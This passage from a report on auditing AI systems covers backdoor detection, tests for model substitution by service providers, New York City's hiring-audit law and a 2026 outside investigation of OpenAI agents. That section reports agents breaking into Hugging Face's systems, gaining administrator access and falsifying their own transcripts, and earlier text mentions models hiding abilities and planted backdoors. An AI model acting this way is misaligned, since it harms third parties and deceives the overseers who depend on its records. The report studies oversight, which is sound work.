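Developers of open models seldom fill this gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. The same report mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so developers can disclose this information. But most models described as open let outsiders test what the model does without learning what went into it. The EU AI Act largely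 accepts this tradeoff through its exemption for many open models.

Outsiders with a model's weights may also be unable to find a planted backdoor, a secret trigger that makes the model misbehave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for certain learning methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with the complete weights and training data.

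### Which model is the service running?

Even with open models, most people rely on a company that runs the model on its own computers. The company may have an incentive to save money by running a compressed version or a different, cheaper model. A customer who has studied the published weights still needs to know whether the answers she receives come from them.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to her own copy of the published model, and collects several answers from each. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two answers will usually differ even if they come from the same model. The test therefore compares the differences between the two sources with the differences within each source. It lines up two answers to the same prompt, counts the positions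 where they match, and calculates:

Distance = average matches within the service's answers + average matches within the copy's answers − 2 × average matches between the two

Suppose two answers from the service match in 12 places on average, and so do two answers from the copy. If an answer from the service and one from the copy also match in 12 places on average, the distance is 0. If they match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers to each prompt into two new piles and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the service is probably running something different from the copy.

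With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically caught compressed or otherwise altered models 77 percent of the time in simulations, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. (Liang co-founded one of the nine companies tested, Together AI, which passed. The paper discloses this.)

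A difference doesn't prove fraud, because a company may have compressed the model, added a hidden watermark to its text, or set one of the controls wrongly. But some differences were as large as if the company had used another model, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that could affect the answers.

A dishonest company could make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this. The auditor uses her copy of the weights to measure how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. She then adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, such as how much randomness the company allows, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. A count that is too high suggests that another model wrote some of the text.

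The researchers tried this with 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, on simulated services that used a different model for a tenth of their answers. The test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 7 percent of the time. Two older tests, including a version of Gao and colleagues', detected no substitutions in the main comparison. In one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, the new test never detected it, even with 400 requests.

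Such tests work best when the auditor has the weights to compare against. For closed models, the best available reference is usually the developer's official service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared official services with unofficial resellers, which are popular in countries where companies such as OpenAI don't sell access. They found that 17 of these resellers had been used for research in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models sold by three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check based on the characteristic style of each model's answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of one set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37 percent through the resellers.

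Zhang and colleagues caution that passing or failing such a check is evidence of which model is running, but not proof. A seller could also switch models after passing. Newer methods may be more accurate. *AgentProv* (2026), for example, identifies models by which software tools they choose to use, and it detected the switch in all 630 pairs of model versions tested. But a seller that recognized the test prompts could still send only those to the real model, so an auditor should make her prompts look like ordinary traffic.

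None of this shows whether the official service runs the model described in the developer's system card, because outsiders have no independent copy of that model. They can still test whether the service has changed. An auditor can save the model's answers on the day of her audit, repeat the same prompts a month later, and run Gao and colleagues' test on the two sets of answers.

### Releasing weights or supervising access

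Weights are as useful to people with bad intentions as they are to auditors. A company that runs its own model can watch for signs of hacking, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it has no such control over copies that other people run.

Retraining was the most useful technique that Taylor and colleagues' investigators had, since showing a model one correct answer was enough to restore the abilities it had been hiding. It also improved some models that weren't hiding anything, so it didn't reliably identify the ones that were. Someone who wanted a model's help with a weapon could try the same technique to recover knowledge that the developer had trained it to withhold. Taylor and colleagues think their models may have been unusually easy to restore, but a developer can't assume that its own model would be harder.

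Goyal and colleagues point out that companies also have commercial reasons to refuse access, including the need to protect trade secrets and private information the model may have absorbed. Those concerns are legitimate, but keeping a model closed doesn't eliminate them. Researchers have extracted training data through ordinary black-box access, and competitors can train their own models on a closed model's answers.

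The case for publishing weights is that a researcher can publish her findings without anyone's permission, her critics can repeat the work on an identical copy, and the company can't end the audit when it becomes embarrassing. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

Supervised access is a compromise in which the auditor works on computers that the company controls. She can read activations and perhaps retrain a copy of the model, but she can't take the weights away. This arrangement would allow most of the investigations described here without making the weights public. The auditor could also compare the copy's answers with the public service's to check that she had been given the model the public uses.

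An auditor who relies on the developer for access loses independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders' access to model internals is still very limited and depends on the developer's discretion. The developer can choose a friendly auditor, allow too little time or restrict what she publishes, so the terms of her access matter as much as the tools she gets.

For models that could help someone cause mass casualties, supervised access seems better than releasing the weights, because a release can't be undone. For less dangerous models, the benefits of letting anyone check probably outweigh the risks. A regulator that relies on supervised access should send in at least two teams that don't share their findings until the end. If only one of them discovers a hidden objective, the public will have some evidence of how far to trust an audit that finds nothing.

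## Published audit results: New York City's hiring law

Few people affected by an AI system will ever see its weights, so an auditor's findings are usually the most they can hope to read. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to make employers publish such findings about commercial hiring software. The City Council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023.

The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates and that an employer relies on heavily in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must examine the tool for racial and sex bias at least once a year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

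Under Local Law 144, an employer can keep using a tool with poor audit results as long as it publishes them, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### The impact ratio

The main result is a number called the impact ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the formula:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

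The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward in the hiring process. In the department's example, 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent) move forward, so the ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women.

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't mention it.

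If a tool scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the audit firm Holistic AI, argues that this measure can't reliably detect bias. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the two shares are equal and their ratio is 1.00. But if the top 20 scorers are all men, an employer that interviews only those 20 will interview no women.

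### How pooling can hide a gap

Many employers rent the same tool from a vendor, and an auditor may combine their data. The table shows how a correct summary of the combined data can hide a problem at one employer.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 90 of 180 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.60 |
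| Both together | 96 of 200 (48%) | 110 of 220 (50%) | 0.96 |

Employer B can post the 0.96 and comply with the law. The rules let an employer rely on an audit of other employers' data if it also gave the auditor its own data, or if it has never used the tool. They set no minimum for how much of the pooled data must come from that employer. Even an employer with enough data for its own audit may use the pooled result.

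Small samples are a good reason to allow pooling. Employer B has only 40 applicants, so even if the tool treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. With 400 applicants and the same selection rates, the gap would be very hard to attribute to chance, and it would lower the pooled ratio to 0.79. But a vendor may pool data from dozens of employers, which could hide even a large employer's gap.

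Pooling employers' data can also create a gap that no single employer has. If women apply mainly to a company that rejects nearly everyone, their pooled selection rate will be low even if every company selects men and women at equal rates. Combining different jobs can mislead readers in the same ways. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study which found that tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

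Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. Two of the six researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring. The researchers often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its posted audit contained. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical figures, probably because they drew on the same analyses. The pooling rule may allow this, but someone who applied to JetBlue can't tell from its report how the tool treated JetBlue's applicants.

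### Applicants missing from the ratios

Auditors leave out applicants whose race or sex is unknown, although the summary must give their number. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could matter. If x applicants are missing and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

Lowest rate = selected / (applicants + x)

Highest rate = (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

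The department's example has 250 such people. If all 250 were rejected women, the selection rate for women would fall to 555 / 1,431, or 39 percent, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.98 to 0.81. The effect can be larger for smaller groups. If all 250 were rejected Black applicants, their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51.

In 83 percent of the published audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. In the worst case, 70 percent of the reported ratios could actually be below 0.8, though Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this case is unlikely. If the applicants with missing data were distributed among the groups in the same way as the others, the figure would be 28 percent. Both figures are limits on what might be true, not estimates of how many tools are biased.

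Some audits used artificial "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. An audit of random scores can't reveal bias in the tool, because the tool didn't produce them.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

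The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same tool on similar candidates, and only one might need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and candidates have no formal way to challenge its decision.

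Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". They list seven possible explanations when an outsider finds nothing:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
- It sends its notices to candidates by email or post.
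- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

The researchers emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The study covered only employers that attract Cornell students, so compliance may differ in restaurants or warehouses.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups. An employer might reasonably decide that a city fine, at most about $550,000 a year by the researchers' calculation, is a smaller risk than publishing evidence that could be used to sue it for discrimination.

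In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53 percent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the more favorable result above, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. It also shows that some employers publish unflattering figures.

### What auditors can see

The law regulates employers, but the tool's vendor often holds the data. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, some of whom had struggled to get records from vendors. One called the vendor "our only adversarial" party. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

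The same auditor told Groves and colleagues that the guidance on choosing data was so vague that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which Groves and colleagues say the rules prohibit. A reader of the summary would probably not notice these problems, because the table would look normal.

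These interviews took place in the second half of 2023, when the industry was new, and practice may have improved since. But the published rules still don't require anyone to compare a summary with the records it is based on.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". Three-quarters of the reviewers' test calls about the law were misrouted. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 compliance issues, while the city had found one.

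The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The Cornell students had the same difficulty. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI conducts the audits that the law requires, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

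The department has since become more active overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees but doesn't fix the audit law.

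### Who can use a posted summary

A rejected candidate can do very little with a published audit. Even if she understands the impact ratios for women or Black applicants, she can't learn from them whether the tool rejected her or whether it made a mistake. The employer's notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Even if it did, she would have no figures on whether its human reviewers were less biased than the tool. She can complain to the city, but she can't sue under Local Law 144. A low ratio might help her in an ordinary discrimination case if it was based on the employer's own applicants.

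The department can use a summary to check whether the audit is recent and includes the required figures, but it needs the records to check whether those figures are true. Wright and colleagues say that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to start investigations itself. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner has subpoena authority, at least under the city's consumer law. If the commissioner could use that authority in hiring cases, the department could ask employer B for its own numbers and discover the 0.60.

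Other agencies deal with discrimination itself. An impact ratio measures whether a practice has unequal effects, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate. This has become less likely. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration is attacking the part of civil rights law that covers practices with unequal effects.

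Researchers can learn the most, because they can compare many summaries. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that didn't match the applicant counts in the same table, and impact ratios above 1, which should be impossible under the city's formula. But they spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports, since the city keeps no public collection. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. As with OpenAI's system card, figures that agree with each other could still be made up.

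### Is it a foundation to build on?

One auditor defended Local Law 144 by comparing it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones. Several said the audits gave them a chance to improve how clients manage data and think about AI. Some auditors now check more than the law requires. The audit described in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), for example, covers a company's governance and risk assessment as well as the required ratios.

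Wright and colleagues criticize the law but accept part of this defense. They think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure their results and ask whether they need the tools. One company told them it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fair the company's human reviewers are, and nobody has to publish information about that.

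The law has created an auditing practice, and the ratios give later lawmakers a common measure to start from. But the published audits are a weak baseline for tracking bias over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new versions appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. If employers are also withholding unfavorable audits, an improvement in the published ratios could simply mean that more employers are withholding them.

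Some of these problems would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive that keeps every version of each audit. The city could also require employers to post their own figures next to the pooled ones. Employer B's page would then show the 0.60 and that it is based on only 20 women and 20 men.

Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio. This would give employers a reason to fix or abandon a biased tool, but also a stronger reason to choose favorable data. New York would therefore need officials or independent auditors who could recalculate the ratios from the applicant records. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois has gone further in one respect, prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026.

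## Access on company premises: the 2026 investigation at OpenAI

Auditors of New York's hiring tools often have to work from whatever records a vendor sends them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave three outside researchers more direct access by letting them study records in its offices. The records were from an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests.

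OpenAI gave the researchers access voluntarily. Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 didn't even require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to cover it. The researchers therefore had to work on terms that OpenAI would accept.

### The terms

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI models could cause catastrophes. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their access:

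- Time: OpenAI initially offered two days on its premises, and later extended this to six days over three visits.
- Questions: the team could address seven agreed questions. These asked which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behavior. OpenAI asked for the last one.
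- Period: the investigation covered June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the records the team reviewed dated from July 7 or later.
- Models: the team could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents, but not the unreleased research model that accounted for the other 95 percent.
- Records: the team could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.
- Publication: the team could describe its terms in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.
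- Payment: METR took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

The terms excluded some of the most important questions. The team could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. It also could not ask how the behavior arose in training, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

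Fortune (2026) reported in September that Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. By then another incident, involving a German wiki, had become public.

### Checking that the records were complete

Investigators who depend on a company for records need a way to tell whether they have received all of them. OpenAI first gave the team about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. It also supplied the messages agents sent one another.

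The researchers used the messages to test whether OpenAI had supplied all the transcripts. They drew messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had supplied only some of the transcripts, many messages would have had no matching transcript.

On the second visit, the team checked 15 messages about the attack and could identify the writer of only three. OpenAI later identified six, and its larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then provided a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search that the team could understand, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time the researchers identified the likely writer of 99 out of 100 messages.

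This check was real verification, because it had failed when the records were incomplete. But with a sample of only 100, the true share could be as low as about 95 percent. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the check would not reveal a missing transcript if the company had also removed that agent's messages. The agents could have tampered with the messages too, since OpenAI copied them only after agents had gained control of part of the system that stored them. METR found no sign that either had happened, though it could not rule out tampering.

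The extra visits also changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained such entries, all apparently small tests. If the investigation had ended after two days, the public might not have learned that these logs were partly unreliable.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models it was investigating, do most of the analysis. The model made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. METR says it can't rule out that the model lied. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's open-weight model would have been a useful check. Running that model on OpenAI's computers need not have exposed any secrets to a competitor.

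### What the investigators could confirm

The table compares some of OpenAI's statements with what the team could establish.

| OpenAI's statement | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| A research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol were involved in the attack | Largely confirmed, though other models may have played a small part |
| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13 | Supported by the transcripts and by Hugging Face's own account |
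| The transcripts given to the team were unredacted | No sign of redaction |
| A model first gained administrator access to the internal software store on June 26 | Not tested, because it was out of scope |
| OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype | Not tested; the team also could not ask whether the prototype might have helped train later products |
| OpenAI has improved its monitoring and the isolation of its models | Not tested, because it was out of scope |

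The evidence for the July 13 date is especially good because some of it comes from Hugging Face, whose records OpenAI doesn't control.

METR did not see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on August 26, so it could not confirm what OpenAI's said. OpenAI states in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. These advisers may have checked some of what METR did not, but OpenAI chose them too.

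METR gave the public details that OpenAI had left out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left the agents' prompt out of its report. METR did not print the prompt either, but it explained that OpenAI had told the agents to use one specified method and warned them that they would fail if they used another. METR also estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

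METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, which challenges the common explanation that they were trying to steal the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives of 100 agents and judged that about 60 percent were mainly trying to learn about the scoring, while about 30 percent were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, so the finding is less certain than it may appear from these numbers.

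### Can a report be independent if the company edits it?

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research prototype.

METR says at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. This helps because readers can't judge the importance of material they can't see, but they have to trust METR's judgment.

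Beyond the redactions, METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It acknowledges that it worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR says it still stands by its conclusions.

Some critics said the report was not independent at all. OpenAI had limited the questions, could redact the answers, and could decline to invite the same researchers next time. The critics argued OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without submitting to a real one. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, stressed that outsiders had examined the incident only "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent." They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, like the National Transportation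 Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. This body could still work with experts such as METR.

METR defends the arrangement as "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought in outsiders during its own investigation, answered their questions and gave them more data when they found gaps. If a company receives only criticism for doing this, another may publish only its own account.

The report is much better evidence than a statement from OpenAI alone, although the critics are right that the terms fell well short of independence. METR disclosed that the early transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, and it listed the questions it was not allowed to answer. A company writing to protect its reputation would probably have left both out.

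METR's concern about precedent is a good reason to accept imperfect terms while access is voluntary, but not to keep it voluntary. If the law gave investigators a right of entry, they wouldn't need to worry that a critical report might keep them from being invited back. The EU's AI Office already has the power to evaluate some models without the developer's consent.

### What a full investigation would need

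On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks outsiders would need. The table compares that list with the access the team got.

| Access METR wants | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
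| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for the agreed period, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the behavior's origins in training were out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that retrain a model without parts of its data | None, for the same reason |

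METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but accepts that a shorter one can be worth doing first because it gives the public basic facts sooner.

The team's access was better suited to establishing what had happened than why. Suppose OpenAI says that a flaw in one part of the prototype's training caused the behavior and that it has since fixed it. An investigator could test the explanation by retraining the model without that part and checking whether the behavior disappears. More transcripts from July would not settle the question, because they show what the agents thought at the time, not how they came to think that way.

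Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. OpenAI gave the team plenty of computing power, and by the third visit the team could process ten times as much text per minute as on the first. The team could then search all 1,300 transcripts, but it still couldn't tell how the prototype would behave in a new situation.

### Trade secrets and security

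OpenAI said it made many of the redactions to protect its intellectual property. This concern is legitimate, because an agent's reasoning may reveal how its developer trained it, and competitors could learn from that. METR has also worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so OpenAI had to trust that its secrets would not reach these rivals through METR.

Security was also a concern. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident, and said its own researchers could no longer use it either. A company would understandably be reluctant to restart a model that had just taken part in a cyberattack, but with the prototype deactivated, nobody outside OpenAI could test the company's account of it. A closely supervised experiment on an isolated computer might have reduced the danger enough to allow such a test.

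Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thinks AI companies exaggerate how hard it is to give outsiders access. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. The comparison shows that companies can allow inspections and still protect their secrets, but not how much access a particular AI investigation needs.

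*Frontier AI Auditing* adds that companies routinely show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. It suggests letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyze it and give the auditors a summary. The auditors would need a way to check the summary, as METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

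Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what investigators publish than to limit what they see. OpenAI followed this approach with the transcripts, giving the team more than a thousand unredacted ones to analyze but allowing only 30 short excerpts in the public report. It could have done the same with the excluded questions, for example by letting the team examine records of earlier incidents in private and publish only whether it found a pattern. Each additional person who learns a secret could still leak it, so investigators should have to explain why they need each kind of material.

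### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* was published in January 2026, six months before the incident. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the research organization AVERI, and several of his many co-authors work at groups that assess AI models, including METR. The paper proposes regular audits of the leading developers that would cover their security, internal use of models and safety decisions as well as the models themselves.

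A headline saying that a company "passed" an audit doesn't show how much the auditors took on trust. The proposal therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and mainly assess a particular system | The best current practice; proposed as the starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and take a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
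| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted, and examine its systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Investigate deeply enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access for higher levels of assurance. This can include access to a model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of important decisions, and interviews with staff.

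The OpenAI investigation doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because it examined one incident, not the whole company. It probably comes closest to AAL-1, since the team saw much confidential material but had to accept OpenAI's word on many points outside the transcripts. The researchers did check for missing transcripts instead of assuming they had them all, which is an example of what higher levels would require.

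The proposal also includes safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It calls for new ways of paying auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

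METR met some of these standards by refusing a fee and disclosing the free computing credits. But the proposal would let auditors widen their investigation when they found something unexpected, whereas METR had to stay within seven questions. The proposal would also let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone seem to go beyond correcting errors.

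The proposal would have auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Regulators who received it could judge whether the redactions hid anything important, so the public would not have to rely entirely on the auditor's word. An audit's conclusions would also expire automatically once the system had changed too much for them to hold.

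### The White House accord

Outside audits will soon become more common in the United States. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

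The companies must hire outside auditors by December 31. The White House expects these auditors to monitor model safety (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Little is publicly known about what the auditors will be able to inspect, and they may not have to publish anything. The companies are also due to hire auditors before they settle the standards for the controls that the auditors will presumably examine. An auditor hired in December might therefore agree to terms that prove too narrow once the standards are settled in January.

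The accord improves on the OpenAI investigation by letting outsiders in before a serious incident occurs. An auditor who already knows a company's systems could also start work much faster when something goes wrong. But each company will hire its own auditor, which may create the financial dependence that *Frontier AI Auditing* warns about. And since the accord is voluntary, a company that refused to show its auditor an important file would be breaking a promise but not necessarily the law.

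Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. Binding rules could give auditors a right to see records and could bar companies from dismissing them for an unfavorable report. If the rules required only that each company have an auditor, a company could comply while giving its auditor very little access.

The companies could answer some of these questions now by publishing their auditors' terms of access, as METR did. Readers would then know whether an auditor chose its own questions, which models it could run and who could edit its findings.

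## Cryptographic proofs and sealed training records

OpenAI cited its intellectual property as a reason for limiting what outside investigators could publish. Cryptography could ease this conflict between secrecy and checking, because it sometimes lets an outsider check a claim about a model or training run without seeing the model or the data. Researchers published several prototypes in 2026, mostly for models much smaller than those the leading companies sell.

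### Four tools

Suppose a hospital pays a firm to fine-tune a language model, which means training a finished model further on the hospital's own data. The firm could save money by skipping some of the training, and the hospital might never notice. Methods for catching this kind of cheating draw on four tools:

- A hash commitment holds the firm to a file without revealing it. The firm gives the hospital only the file's hash, the short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the firm later hands over the file, the hospital can check it against the hash. The firm usually adds random characters before hashing, so that nobody can discover the contents by hashing guesses.
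- A signed attestation is a statement such as "this model came from this dataset and this program", with the hashes of the files and a digital signature. The signer creates the signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether it has changed since.
- Secure hardware is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't tamper with. The chip measures the program loaded there and signs the result, so a distant customer can learn which program ran.
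- A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, an insurer could prove that its secret model decides claims accurately on an auditor's test cases.

### Replaying parts of a training run

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) designed *REPLAYAUDIT* for cases like the hospital's. It works in four stages:

1. The hospital and the firm agree on the starting model, data and settings, and commit to them.
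2. After each training step, the firm records hashes of the model's state and of the examples it used, along with figures such as how far the weights moved. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so changing a record would also change all the later ones. Every few steps the firm saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the state of training.
3. When training ends, the firm sends the auditor a final hash that seals the whole chain. Only then does the auditor choose which steps to check, so the firm can't know in advance where it needs to be honest.
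4. For each chosen step, the firm hands over the preceding checkpoint and the examples that followed it. The auditor repeats the training from there and compares the results with the sealed records, down to the last bit.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps. They planted a false error score at step 19, a false figure for the weight change at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. They then drew ten steps at random to audit. The first seven passed, but step 35 failed because the record gave a weight change of zero and the replay gave 0.085. The audit stopped there, before reaching step 51, and step 19 was not among the ten drawn. Separate checks of those two steps caught both falsifications.

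One random draw can't show how often the method would succeed. With a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, the auditing program rejected falsified runs in all nine tests and accepted an honest run in all 29 attempts.

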